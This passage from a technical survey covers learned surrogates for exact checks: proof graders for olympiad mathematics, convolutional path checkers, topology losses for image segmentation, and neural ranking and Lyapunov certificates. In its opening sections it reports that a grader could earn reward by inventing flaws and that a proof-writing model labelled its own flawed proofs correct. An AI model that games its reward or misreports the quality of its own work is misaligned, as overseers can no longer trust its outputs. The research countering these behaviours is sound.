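where s is the expert's score.

A grader could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing flaws. Experts therefore also rated the grader's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues used these ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws are real. Multiplying the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, without changing the accuracy of the scores. These quality ratings came from the meta-verifier itself, so they are weaker evidence than new expert ratings would be.

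Training samples several proofs of the same problem from the proof writer and makes those with above-average grader scores more likely. No gradient passes through the grader, so its slope does not matter, but a wrong score can still reward the wrong proof.

The proof writer also has to assess its own work. The grader's score for the proof makes up 76% of the reward, and the quality of the self-assessment makes up 24%. A worthless proof can still earn 0.24 if the writer marks it as 0, but it earns nothing if the writer marks it as perfect. Shao and colleagues added the self-assessment because the writer tended to label its own proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found mistakes.

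As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for experts to find, and labelling took longer. For the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automatic procedure. The grader analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a flaw. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported flaws, the proof received a 1. Shao and colleagues say that these labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure. The surrogate was now labelling its own training data, so if both models missed a kind of flaw, proofs with that flaw would be labelled correct.

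Experts graded the final results. Using a search that generated many proofs and checked each one 64 times, the model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results are good evidence that training with a learned grader can produce real improvements, at least on problems of a familiar type.

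Later projects reused the approach. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a small proof-writing model that was first trained on proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2 and then trained with GPT-OSS-20B, a small general-purpose language model, as the grader. The project chose this grader partly for speed, since a slow grader holds up the whole training process. It also dropped problems that the proof-writing model never solved or already solved at least 70% of the time.

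In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) applied a similar reward, without the self-assessment part, to NVIDIA's large model Nemotron 3 Ultra. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. During the contest, several versions of the model graded each proof, and the search stopped when a proof received full marks in all 16 judgments.

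Moshkov and colleagues later used 300 proofs from a separate set of problems to test different rules for accepting a proof. They treated the verdict of three other companies' language models as correct.

| Graders | Perfect judgments required | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
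| Model trained on written proofs and reviews | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialised models | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both specialised models | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both specialised models | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The set contains unusually many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so the rates are mainly useful for comparing rules. No rule reduced both false positives and false negatives. Moshkov and colleagues chose the strictest rule for two models because a false positive ends the search with a wrong proof, while a false negative only prolongs it. In training, the same rule would deny credit to four out of five correct proofs.

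Repeating the judgments does not help when the graders share a mistake. One accepted proof in the test relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion, but all three versions of Nemotron gave it full marks eight times out of eight. At the IMO, Nemotron's graders and the three outside models both estimated the total at about 32 points, because both gave too much credit to proofs of problems 3 and 6, for which the official graders awarded one point each. Those outside models also supplied the verdicts treated as correct in the table, so the real false positive rate may be higher than 1.1%.

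## Convolutional filters as approximate checkers of paths and connectedness

When a network's output is a grid, such as an image, a map or a game level, a learned surrogate for the constraint is usually a convolutional network. A-NeSI, for example, used one to imitate Dijkstra's algorithm. These networks are well suited to rules about neighbouring cells, but rules about paths and connectedness are harder for them because whether two distant cells are connected can depend on any cell in between.

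### What a filter computes

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 × 3. The computer centres it on each cell of the input, multiplies each covered value by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. A nonlinear function, such as a threshold, turns each sum into a new value. These values form another grid, and the next layer can apply further filters to it.

A filter uses the same weights at every position, so it can express a rule that holds everywhere on the grid. One such rule is that two horizontally adjacent cells may not both contain an obstacle. A filter with weight 1 at its centre and to the right, and 0 elsewhere, gives a sum of 2 exactly where the rule fails, so a threshold between 1 and 2 detects every violation. One layer is enough for a grid of any size, and training has to find only nine weights and a threshold.

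### Flood fill as a repeated filter

Flood fill is the standard way to check for a path between two cells. It marks the starting cell, then keeps marking open cells next to marked ones until there are none left to mark. A path exists if and only if the goal cell is marked at the end.

Each round of flood fill is a convolution. Let a cell's mark be 1 or 0, and let "open" be 1 for an open cell and 0 for a wall. The filter has weight 1 on the cell itself and its four neighbours, and 0 in the corners. The new mark is 1 if

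(sum of the five marks) + 5 × open − 5.5 > 0

and 0 otherwise. For an open cell, the sum must exceed 0.5, so one marked neighbour is enough. For a wall it would have to exceed 5.5, which five marks can never do.

In the grid below, the start is at the top left and the goal at the bottom right. The number in each open cell is the round in which the cell is marked.

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
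|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | wall | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 | wall | 5 | wall | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | wall | 10 (goal) |

In round 4, the bottom cell of column 3 has one marked neighbour, so the expression is 1 + 5 − 5.5 = 0.5 and the cell is marked. The wall beside the start also has one marked neighbour in round 1, but its expression is 1 + 0 − 5.5 = −4.5, so it stays unmarked.

The check marks the goal in round 10, so if it stopped after nine rounds, it would wrongly report that there is no path. Stopping early can cause only false negatives, because every marked cell is reachable. The bounded rule "halts within 1,000 steps" can also cause only false negatives. For paths, however, a sufficient number of rounds is known in advance, because no shortest path can be longer than the number of open cells.

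These weights come, up to a common factor λ, from *Critical Percolation as a Framework to Analyze the Training of Deep Networks* (Ringel and de Bem, 2018), which presents a deep network that performs flood fill on mazes. Ringel and de Bem replaced the threshold with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. By checking all 1,024 combinations of nine marks and one wall or open cell, they proved that the network stays exact if λ is at least about 9.73. With a smaller λ, the small values left in unmarked cells build up from layer to layer and produce false positives, cells that switch on although no path reaches them.

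Even a smooth function can have a gradient too small to be useful. For the wall beside the start, the sigmoid's input is −4.5 × 9.73, or about −43.8, and the derivative of that cell's mark with respect to its "open" value is only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. A network that generates mazes would therefore get practically no signal to remove that wall.

A softer variant sets each cell's value to the probability that the cell is open times the largest value among its neighbours. Repeated often enough, this computes the probability of the most likely path. Suppose the bottom cell of column 2 is open with probability 0.6, the top cell of column 2 with probability 0.2, and the other cells are certain. The goal is reachable with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, but the variant returns 0.6. Its value never exceeds the true probability, because the goal is reachable whenever the most likely path is open. But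 its slopes for the bottom and top cells are 1 and 0, while the exact slopes are 0.8 and 0.4, so the second route would contribute no gradient during training.

### How far a stack of filters reaches

An output cell's receptive field is the part of the input that can affect it. With one 3 × 3 layer, the receptive field extends one cell in each direction, and with L stacked layers it extends L cells. In a game level 28 columns wide, the first and last columns are 27 apart, so an output cell in the last column can depend on the first column only if there are at least 27 such layers.

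A network can cover the same distance in fewer layers by using larger filters, dilation, which spreads a filter's weights over more distant cells, or pooling, which merges blocks of cells into one. However, pooling can destroy the information that determines whether cells are connected. If a 2 × 2 block counts as open whenever any of its cells is open, a wall one cell thick can disappear.

A large enough receptive field is necessary but not sufficient. In the grid above, four layers cover the distance from start to goal, but flood fill needs ten because the path winds. Ringel and de Bem note that in the worst case the required depth grows with the number of cells in the maze, since a path can wind through a large share of them. For the random mazes they studied, the typical depth required is much lower, roughly the maze's side length to the power 1.2.

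### Minsky and Papert's theorem

The best-known result on the limits of local checks comes from *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969). It concerns an early kind of network in which one layer of threshold units reads the image and a single output unit takes a weighted sum of their outputs. If each threshold unit reads only a region of limited diameter, or only a limited number of pixels, no choice of weights can decide for every image whether the figure in it is connected, as described in *Rosenblatt's first theorem and frugality of deep learning* (Kirdin, Sidorov and Zolotykh, 2022).

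The argument for limited diameter is short. It uses an image of three long horizontal bars. At each end, a short vertical piece joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar. The figure is connected exactly when the two pieces join the middle bar to different bars, since otherwise one bar is left separate.

Make the bars so long that no unit reads both ends. The total vote is then a left part A plus a right part B, each of which depends only on whether the piece at that end goes up or down. With an output threshold of t, a correct perceptron needs

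A(up) + B(down) ≥ t and A(down) + B(up) ≥ t

for the two connected figures, and

A(up) + B(up) < t and A(down) + B(down) < t

for the two others. Adding the first pair of inequalities shows that the four terms together are at least 2t, and adding the second pair shows that they are less than 2t, which is a contradiction.

The argument also holds if each unit is itself a complex network. It therefore covers a deep convolutional network whose receptive field is shorter than the bars, if the network's final score is a weighted sum over positions. Such a network can detect local signs of a break, but it cannot decide connectedness in general.

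Without the restrictions, one layer is enough in principle. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, had already proved that it can separate any two sets of black-and-white images if it has one unit for each possible image, which means up to 2ⁿ units for images with n pixels.

A deep network can be much smaller than a shallow one. Kirdin and colleagues study a puzzle in which n tangled paths lead from n guests to n dishes in L stages, and the network must match each guest to a dish. Their shallow network has one hidden unit for each of the (n!)ᴸ possible drawings, or about 6 × 10²⁰ units for five guests and ten stages. A deep network can work through the stages in order, so its size grows only as a second-order polynomial. Flood fill also needs few weights, because every layer reuses the same ones.

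### Whether training finds the flood fill

Training may fail to find an exact check even when the network can represent one. Ringel and de Bem tested this by training networks with the same design as their exact network, starting from random weights. The networks had to determine whether a path led from a marked starting square to the centre of a random maze.

One experiment used 16 × 16 mazes, 16 layers and 10,000 training mazes. When the initial filter weights were all positive, three of seven runs reached an error of about 9%, compared with a baseline of 50%. These networks learned a version of flood fill that spreads in a checkerboard pattern and sometimes misses the goal. When the initial weights could also be negative, none of 14 runs got below 44%. The networks in these runs improved slightly on the baseline by learning that mazes with many walls near the centre are less likely to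 have a solution, and they ignored the starting square.

On 32 × 32 mazes, the networks learned a rule of thumb of this kind in every run. Ringel and de Bem then tried to make such rules useless by pairing each maze with five starting squares that had a path and five that had none. The networks' error rose to 50%, because they ignored almost all of the input instead of learning flood fill.

These experiments from 2018 were small, and better training methods might succeed where they failed. They still show that moderate accuracy is weak evidence that a network has learned to check for paths. A network can classify some mazes correctly just by counting walls near the centre.

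### Pipes and playable levels in Super Mario

*Efficient Generation of Structured Objects with Constrained Adversarial Networks* tests a local rule and a path rule on Super Mario Bros. levels. It starts from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into levels and a discriminator learns to tell these levels from real ones. The generator is trained to make the discriminator fail. A constrained adversarial network (CAN) adds semantic loss to the generator's loss. Each level is a grid of 14 × 28 tiles, and the generator outputs a probability for each of 13 tile types at each position.

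The local rule concerns green pipes, which consist of a top-left and a top-right tile above one or more pairs of body tiles. Di Liello, Ardino and colleagues (2020) list the rule's clauses in *Supplementary Material for Efficient Generation of Structured Objects with Constrained Adversarial Networks*. For example, a top-left tile must have a top-right tile beside it and a body-left tile below it, and a body-left tile must have a top-left or another body-left tile above it.

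A formula for every arrangement of pipes in a whole level would be extremely large, but each clause involves only adjacent tiles. The researchers compiled a circuit for a single 2 × 2 window and slid it across the level one tile at a time, like a filter. If the generator assigns "top-left" a probability of 0.7 in one position and "body-left" a probability of 0.4 in the position below, the clause requiring "body-left" below "top-left" fails with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The circuit combines such cases exactly within the window. A pipe of any height is valid if all its windows are, so a small receptive field is enough for this constraint.

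| | GAN | CAN |
|---|---|---|
| Valid levels | 47.6% ± 8.3 | 83.2% ± 4.8 |
| Pipe tiles per level | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Difference between levels (L1 norm) | 0.0115 | 0.0110 |
| Training time | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 2 min |

The networks trained for 12,000 passes on 1,404 samples from seven maps. A generator can also satisfy the rule by leaving out pipes, so the constraint was added only after 5,000 passes, and its weight then rose gradually to 0.2. The variety of the levels hardly changed.

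A level is playable if the character can get from the leftmost to the rightmost column under the game's physics, which include jumps. A formula listing all possible routes would be far too large, so Di Liello and colleagues replaced the exact check with a convolutional network that predicts, for each tile, whether the character can reach it from the left edge. They trained the network on data from an A* agent, which plays the level by searching through possible moves. They then applied semantic loss to the predicted map of reachable tiles, but the supplement does not give the formula they used.

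According to the supplement, the network has eight convolutional layers, with filters growing from 3 × 3 in the first to 17 × 17 in the last, followed by two dense layers that output a prediction for each tile. The filters extend 1 cell to each side in the first layer and one more in each later layer, so the receptive field extends 36 cells in every direction and covers the whole level. With 3 × 3 filters, this would take 27 layers. The drawbacks are that the network has about 11 million weights and only eight layers in which to follow a route that may take many more steps. Presumably it recognises typical passages and obstacles instead of tracing each route.

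Di Liello and colleagues report that the network's accuracy and F1 score both exceed 94%. They don't say which levels they tested it on, or how the errors divide into false positives and false negatives. If the figure counts tiles, as the form of the output suggests, 94% accuracy allows about 23 wrong tiles in a 392-tile level. A single wrong tile at the edge of a gap can change whether the level is playable. The labels are also estimates, since the agent's results differ between runs and the supplement's examples average them over 100 runs.

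Separate networks were trained on two levels that are hard to complete, with just over 120 samples from each level. The A* agent then tried to complete 1,000 new levels generated by each model.

| Method | Playable, level 1-3 | Playable, level 3-3 | Time per new level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 9.8% | 13.0% | 40 milliseconds |
| GAN with search | 65.9% | 64.2% | 22 minutes |
| CAN | 71.6% | 62.3% | 40 milliseconds |

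The search method leaves the generator unchanged and uses an evolutionary algorithm to look for random inputs that produce playable levels, running the A* agent on each candidate. Ahmed and colleagues describe the experiment again in their 2024 chapter and add that both methods used the same GAN architecture, training setting and agent. At 22 minutes per level, the search method takes about 15 days of computation to produce 1,000 levels, while the CAN takes 40 seconds. Adding the constraint lengthened training by less than 20 minutes, though the learned checker also had to be trained beforehand.

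This is good evidence that training with a learned path checker can improve a generator's levels, because the agent, not the learned checker, judged the final levels. The increase from about 10% to about 70% is far too large to be chance. The comparison with search is less certain because the table gives no spread across training runs, and results on the pipe task varied by several points from run to run.

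It is also unclear why nearly three in ten levels on 1-3, and more on 3-3, remained unplayable. The generator may not have satisfied the learned checker, or it may have satisfied the checker with levels that the agent could not complete. Reporting the checker's outputs on the final levels would have distinguished between these explanations. A user can run the agent on finished levels and discard those it cannot complete. One conference reviewer of *Efficient Generation of Structured Objects with Constrained Adversarial Networks* raised the broader concern that learning to predict the information a constraint needs may be hard for more general problems.

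### Connected vessels in images

A similar problem arises in medical image analysis. A segmentation network labels each pixel, for example as blood vessel or background. A small gap in a segmented vessel can make the result useless for simulating blood flow, even if almost every pixel is right. Unlike in the Mario experiments, each training image comes with a correct answer, and an ordinary program can quickly count the connected pieces of a finished segmentation. The difficulty is turning connectedness into a loss with a useful gradient.

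The usual measure of overlap is the Dice score, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correctly marked, wrongly marked and missed pixels. Suppose a vessel is 100 pixels long and 3 wide, and the prediction is perfect except for a one-pixel-long gap across the vessel's full width. The Dice score is 594/597, or 0.995, although the predicted vessel is in two pieces.

In an early remedy from 2018, Agata Mosinska and colleagues passed the prediction and the correct mask through VGG, a network trained to classify photographs, and penalised differences between the outputs of its convolutional filters. These filters respond to edges, corners and textures, so a gap in a line changes their outputs in several places. However, VGG was not trained to assess connectedness, and each filter output depends on a limited region. The loss is therefore a surrogate for local signs of a break,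 not for connectedness across the whole mask.

**Skeletons.** The clDice loss compares centre lines, or skeletons. As *Towards High-Quality Image Segmentation* (2026) explains, it compares the skeleton of the prediction with the full correct mask, and the skeleton of the correct mask with the full prediction. The share of the predicted skeleton that lies inside the correct mask is the precision T_prec, and the share of the correct skeleton that lies inside the prediction is the sensitivity T_sens. *TMAL* (2026) gives the score as their harmonic mean:

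clDice = 2 × T_prec × T_sens / (T_prec + T_sens)

Computing the skeleton resembles flood fill in that both apply a local filter repeatedly. Local minimum and maximum operations erode the shape from its edges, one layer of pixels per round, and they work on probabilities as well as on binary masks. The number of rounds depends on the vessel's thickness, not its length.

clDice mainly makes thin vessels count as much as thick ones. If an image has two vessels, each 100 pixels long, one 20 pixels wide and the other one pixel wide, missing the thin one entirely gives a Dice score of 0.98 but a clDice score of 0.67. For the one-pixel gap, though, both scores are about 0.995. clDice measures how much of the centre line is covered, so it is still a proxy for connectedness.

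**Persistent homology**, a method from topology, tracks connected pieces, loops and cavities exactly at every threshold. In a row of five pixels with vessel probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, a first piece appears at 0.9 as the threshold falls from 1, a second appears at 0.7, and the two merge at 0.3. The second piece exists separately over a range of 0.4. If the correct mask has only one piece, the loss penalises that range, and gradient descent can shorten it by raising the third pixel or lowering the fourth.

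*Sparse cubical complexes for efficient topology-preservation in image data* (Berger, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) points out that every such appearance and disappearance belongs to a specific pixel, which makes a gradient possible. An early loss of this kind compares only the ranges in the prediction with those in the correct mask, so it can match a piece in one corner with a piece in another. A later method, Betti matching, also requires the matched features to correspond in space.

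The exact check is slow on three-dimensional images, which have about eight elements to process per voxel (a three-dimensional pixel). A block of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels has almost 17 million elements, and the worst-case running time grows with the cube of that number. Good software runs far faster than the worst case but still takes seconds per block.

### Which segmentation loss works best

*TopoMortar* (Valverde, Koga and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for testing whether such losses teach a network topology or only help with small datasets and poor labels. The dataset contains 420 photographs of brick walls, in which the network must mark the mortar. The mortar should form one connected piece, and each brick is a hole in it. The table gives the average error in the number of pieces and holes over ten training runs, on walls like those in training and on unfamiliar ones with shadows,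 graffiti, odd colours or objects in the way.

| Loss | Pieces, similar walls | Pieces, unfamiliar walls | Holes, unfamiliar walls | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (cross-entropy and Dice) | 3.3 | 197.3 | 87.8 | 2.3 |
| clDice | 1.2 | 81.3 | 51.6 | 3.1 |
| Skeleton Recall | 3.1 | 180.2 | 96.8 | 7.1 |
| TopoLoss (persistent homology) | 3.1 | 193.3 | 99.3 | 49.6 |
| Ordinary, with random colour changes | 1.9 | 69.7 | 53.3 | not given |
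| clDice, with random colour changes | 0.6 | 16.5 | 15.1 | not given |

Skeleton Recall is similar to clDice but needs less compute and uses only the skeleton of the correct mask. It did best when the labels were noisy, while clDice did best in most other settings. Training with the persistent-homology loss took 16 times as long as training with clDice, and the results were hardly better than with the ordinary loss.

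Randomly changing the colours of the training images helped the ordinary loss about as much as switching to clDice did. Part of an apparent gain in topology can therefore come from better recognition in general. But clDice kept a large advantage when the colour changes were used with both losses, which suggests that it also helps the network learn structure. Valverde and colleagues also warn that on CREMI, a popular dataset of brain tissue, they could make any of the losses look best by choosing the random seed.

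Berger and colleagues judge persistent homology more favourably, using a faster form of Betti matching. Their loss, sparseBM, skips regions confidently classed as background when computing the matching. This made the topological computation up to 78 times faster on images of airways. In three dimensions, the loss added 5% to 15% to total training time. They measured errors by counting the topological features with no match in the correct mask.

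| Dataset | Ordinary loss | clDice | sparseBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airways | 102 | 84.8 | 18.8 |
| Cell boundaries | 367,300 | 208,700 | 80,000 |
| Brain metastases | 5.87 | 5.33 | 4.16 |
| Heart muscle, 3D | 3.73 | 2.52 | 2.19 |
| Retinal vessels, 2D | 64.7 | 59.4 | 40.3 |
| Heart muscle, 2D | 0.241 | 0.116 | 0.109 |

sparseBM has an advantage in these figures because it trains on the same error that the table reports. On the airways, the methods' clDice scores hardly differ, at 0.900 for the ordinary loss and 0.906 for sparseBM. This may be because, as in the worked example of the gap, a break can add an unmatched piece while barely changing the skeleton overlap. clDice was designed for tubes, and training with it on cell boundaries, which form sheets, lowered even the clDice score, from 0.766 to 0.681.

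Different measures and setups probably explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Both tested clDice on FIVES, a collection of retinal images. Valverde and colleagues found that it reduced the error in the number of pieces by 61%, whereas Berger and colleagues found that it reduced unmatched features by 8%. The brick-wall study also used the early kind of persistent-homology loss, which ignores location. Newer local losses complicate the ranking further. *ContextLoss* (2025), which gives extra weight to the surroundings of critical pixels, reports repairing 44% more missed connections than clDice on one set of retinal images.

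Neither comparison includes the VGG loss, so neither shows whether its pretrained filters can compete with losses designed for topology. Berger and colleagues compared full and sparse Betti matching on airway blocks small enough for the full computation. Training with the ordinary loss left 129 errors, compared with 25.1 for full matching and 20.2 for sparse matching. They suggest that full matching did worse than sparse because it partly trains the network to correct faint background features, which disappear anyway when the output is rounded to a mask.

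## The view that the network should produce something an exact checker can confirm

Every surrogate discussed so far estimates the verdict of an exact check. For an undecidable class, some of those estimates must be wrong, and no procedure can find all the wrong ones. Advocates of certificates therefore have the network produce a certificate, an object from which the property follows, which an exact checker then accepts or rejects. The network only searches for certificates, so its mistakes waste time but don't lead to a false conclusion.

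Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, separates proof rules from certificates. A proof rule lists conditions on a function and guarantees that the desired property holds if some function meets them. A certificate is a function that meets those conditions. Mathematicians prove the rule once, but each new program or system needs its own certificate.

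### A ranking function by hand

The usual certificate of termination is a ranking function, which assigns a number to each state of a program. The number must fall by at least a fixed amount in every pass through the loop, and it must never start a pass below a fixed bound. No number can keep falling like this forever, so the loop must end. Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, give this loop over the integers as an example:

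while x < y or x < z: add 1 to x

The function −x falls by 1 in each pass, but it has no lower bound that holds for every starting state. Nor does y + z − x. With x = 5, y = −1,000 and z = 10, its value is already −995, and the loop still has five passes to go. A function that works is

f(x, y, z) = max(y − x, 0) + max(z − x, 0)

This function is never negative. Whenever the loop makes another pass, x is below y or below z, so at least one of the two terms is 1 or more, and adding 1 to x lowers that term by 1. The other term also falls by 1 or stays at 0. From x = 0, y = 2 and z = 3, for example, f takes the values 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the loop ends after three passes.

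The argument covers infinitely many starting states without running the program. A solver can check it by searching for integers that let the loop continue without making f fall by 1. Whether such integers exist is decidable when the formula only adds and compares integers. If the loop multiplies integers of unlimited size, no decision procedure exists in general, and the solver may return no answer.

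### Why a failed search proves nothing

Practical tools search only some families of functions, such as linear ones. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, describe a loop that always ends (ignoring integer overflow) but has no linear ranking function:

while x > 0: subtract y from x, then add 1 to y

Starting from x = 3 and y = −2, x takes the values 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3 and 0. One pass lowers a linear candidate ax + by + c by ay − b. If a is not zero, this amount is negative for some values of y, and the candidate rises for those values. If a is zero, the candidate depends only on y. A candidate that falls as y grows then has no lower bound, because y can start at any value.

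The loop ends because y eventually becomes positive, after which x falls in every pass. The proof uses the function −y while y is zero or negative, and the function x from then on. A tool that tries only linear functions finds nothing for either this loop or one that runs forever.

A larger family of functions would settle more cases, but never all of them. Li and colleagues note that every deterministic program that terminates has a ranking function. If a single checker that always stops could confirm a certificate for every program that halts on all inputs, an algorithm could try all certificates in order of length and eventually confirm every such program. This is impossible because halting on all inputs is not semi-decidable. So for any such checker, some terminating programs have no certificate that it can confirm.

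### Training a network to rank a loop

Giacobbe and colleagues use a small neural network as the ranking function. They run the program on random inputs and record its variables at the start of each pass. Each pair of consecutive records, s and s′, adds this term to the loss:

max(f(s′) − f(s) + δ, 0)

The term is zero if f falls by at least δ. The network's output is a sum of non-negative quantities with fixed non-negative weights, so it cannot be negative, regardless of training. After training, the solver Z3 checks that f falls from every possible state, including those that no run visited. If the check fails, the method reports an inconclusive result.

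In the main experiment, the networks had seven neurons and learned from 1,000 runs of each program. Each tool had 60 seconds per program, and the neural results are averages over five repetitions.

| Tool | Proved, of 110 existing benchmark programs | Proved, of 14 new programs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural ranking functions | 84.2 | 13 |
| AProVE | 98 | 3 |
| Ultimate | 95 | 1 |
| DynamiTe | 77 | 7 |

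The neural method proved 76.6% of the existing programs, fewer than the two best conventional tools. Giacobbe and colleagues wrote the 14 new programs to include features those tools handle badly, such as nonlinear loop conditions and conditions joined by "or". The results suggest that the neural method complements conventional tools but does not replace them. The existing programs are short loops known to terminate, because the selection left out programs with function calls or more than two levels of nesting.

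The failures show that a missing certificate reveals little. One loop replaces x with −2x + 10 while x is positive. It makes more than one pass only if x starts at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so random runs provide almost no training data. In another program, the variables i and j are always equal at the start of a pass. Training can produce 100 − j, which is a correct ranking function, but the solver cannot confirm it unless someone adds the fact that i equals j.

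Language models can also propose ranking functions. Li and colleagues' system, RAINFALL, prompts a model to add a ranking function to a C program as extra code and assertions. It then checks that the model has not altered the original program, that the assertions cover every condition of the proof rule, and that they hold. If a check fails, RAINFALL prompts the model again with a description of the problem, and sometimes a counterexample, without changing the model's weights.

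With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 programs (93.0%). PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category of the 2026 software verification competition, proved 311, and the two together proved 346. All 358 programs terminate, including the 25 for which RAINFALL answered "unknown".

### Retraining on counterexamples

In neural Lyapunov control, training uses the solver's counterexamples to update the network's weights. A Lyapunov function is the analogue, for a physical system, of a loop's ranking function. It is zero at the desired resting state, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. If such a function exists, the system returns to rest after a small enough disturbance.

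Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, train a controller and a Lyapunov function V together, using the loss

V(0)² + average over sampled states x of [max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x))]

where V̇(x) is the rate at which V changes as the system moves through x. A solver then searches the whole region for a state that violates the conditions. Any state it finds joins the training set, and the cycle repeats until the solver proves that none is left.

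In a small example, x changes at the rate −x + x³ − kx, where k is the strength of the controller, and the system must return to rest from any x between −2 and 2. Training adjusts only k, with V fixed at x², so V̇ = −2x²(1 + k − x²).

1. Training starts with k = 0 and the states 0.5 and −0.8. There V̇ is −0.375 and −0.46, so the loss is zero.
2. The solver finds a violation at x = 1.5, where V̇ is 5.625.
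3. With 1.5 in the training set, the loss is positive, and gradient descent raises k to about 1.25.
4. The solver finds another violation, say at 1.9, and k rises to about 2.61.
5. Once k exceeds 3, no violation exists between −2 and 2, and the solver can prove it.

The original samples gave no hint of a problem, whereas each counterexample directs training to a region where the current controller fails.

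Chang and colleagues found certificates for a pendulum, a vehicle following a path, a hovering ducted fan and a two-link robot. The region from which the system provably returns to rest was 300% to 600% larger than with a standard linear method. For the robot, learning took 6,000 units of time, presumably seconds, while the solver took only 458.

The solver did not check a tiny ball around the resting state, where numerical errors would dominate, so the proof does not cover the last part of the motion. For the fan and the robot, the two hardest systems, Chang and colleagues also used slightly weaker conditions than the theorem requires, to avoid numerical trouble in the solver.

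Later work changes both the search for counterexamples and the network. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) uses a mixed-integer solver, which handles continuous and yes-or-no variables together, and trains either on all the counterexamples it finds or directly against the worst one. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) uses gradient search to find counterexamples during training, which is faster than using computationally intensive solvers, but a guarantee still requires an exact check. *PolarNet* (2026) describes networks whose architecture makes V positive away from the resting state, so the loss doesn't need to include that condition.

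### Errors on a known side

The equations of a pendulum contain a sine, and questions about real numbers with sines are undecidable in general. Chang and colleagues can still obtain proofs because their solver, dReal, is δ-complete. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, define this property for formulas whose variables have bounded ranges. For a chosen tolerance δ, the solver must return one of two answers:

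- **"Unsatisfiable"** means that the formula has no solution.
- **"δ-satisfiable"** means that the formula has a solution after every equation f = 0 is loosened to |f| ≤ δ.

An answer of "unsatisfiable" is always correct, but "δ-satisfiable" means only that the constraints can be met to within the tolerance δ. For example, x² = −0.001 has no solution between −1 and 1, but at x = 0 the two sides differ by only 0.001. With δ = 0.01, the solver may return either answer. For x² = −1, it must return "unsatisfiable".

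A computer working with finite precision cannot always tell zero from a very small number, and the tolerance makes this unnecessary. For a single equation f = 0, the proof of decidability works roughly as follows:

1. Lay a grid over the region, fine enough that f changes by less than δ/4 between any point and the nearest grid point.
2. Compute f at every grid point with an error below δ/8.
3. Return "δ-satisfiable" if some computed value is within δ/2 of zero, and "unsatisfiable" otherwise.

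If f is exactly zero somewhere, the computed value at the nearest grid point is within 3δ/8 of zero, so the procedure cannot miss that solution. If a computed value is within δ/2 of zero, the true value there is within 5δ/8, so the loosened equation holds. But a grid with 100 steps for each of the fan's six variables would have a trillion points, so practical solvers instead use interval arithmetic to rule out whole boxes at a time.

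Chang and colleagues use the solver to search for a violation of the Lyapunov conditions. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no violation exists, so the solver never accepts an invalid certificate, barring bugs. It can reject a valid certificate that comes within δ of a violation. This does little harm, because the supposed counterexample becomes a training state and adds nothing to the loss if the conditions hold there.

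The direction of the error depends on how the question is phrased. If a designer instead asked whether some setting of a controller satisfies a constraint, "δ-satisfiable" would mean acceptance, and any errors would be false positives.

### Certificates for systems with noise

In a system with random disturbances, V can rise by chance, so the proof rule requires only that it fall on average. A random quantity whose expected future value never exceeds its present value is called a supermartingale. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, train a network V that is never negative, is at most α in every starting state, is at least β in every unsafe state, and falls on average until the system reaches its target. Their theorem then gives

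P(reaching the target without entering the unsafe region) ≥ 1 − α/β

Suppose α is 1 and β is 10. V starts at no more than 1 and cannot rise on average, so its average is still at most 1 if each run stops on entering the unsafe region. V is at least 10 in that region and never negative, so the system avoids the region with a probability of at least 90%. Two further thresholds give a similar bound on the probability of remaining in the target.

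To check a trained network, the verifier divides the state space into boxes and computes guaranteed bounds on V and its average rate of change in each box. If the bounds do not show whether the certificate's conditions hold in a box, the verifier splits that box. Loose bounds can make it reject a valid certificate but never accept an invalid one.

Neustroev and colleagues obtained certificates for two systems with two variables each, a pendulum with a neural controller and a random process common in finance. Over five random seeds, training needed an average of 3.2 rounds of verification for the pendulum and 11.2 for the financial process, at about 15 and 21 seconds per round. They did not compare the method with others because they knew of none for this problem. Splitting a box produces four smaller ones when there are two variables, but would produce 64 with six.

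### Training on everything the network can output

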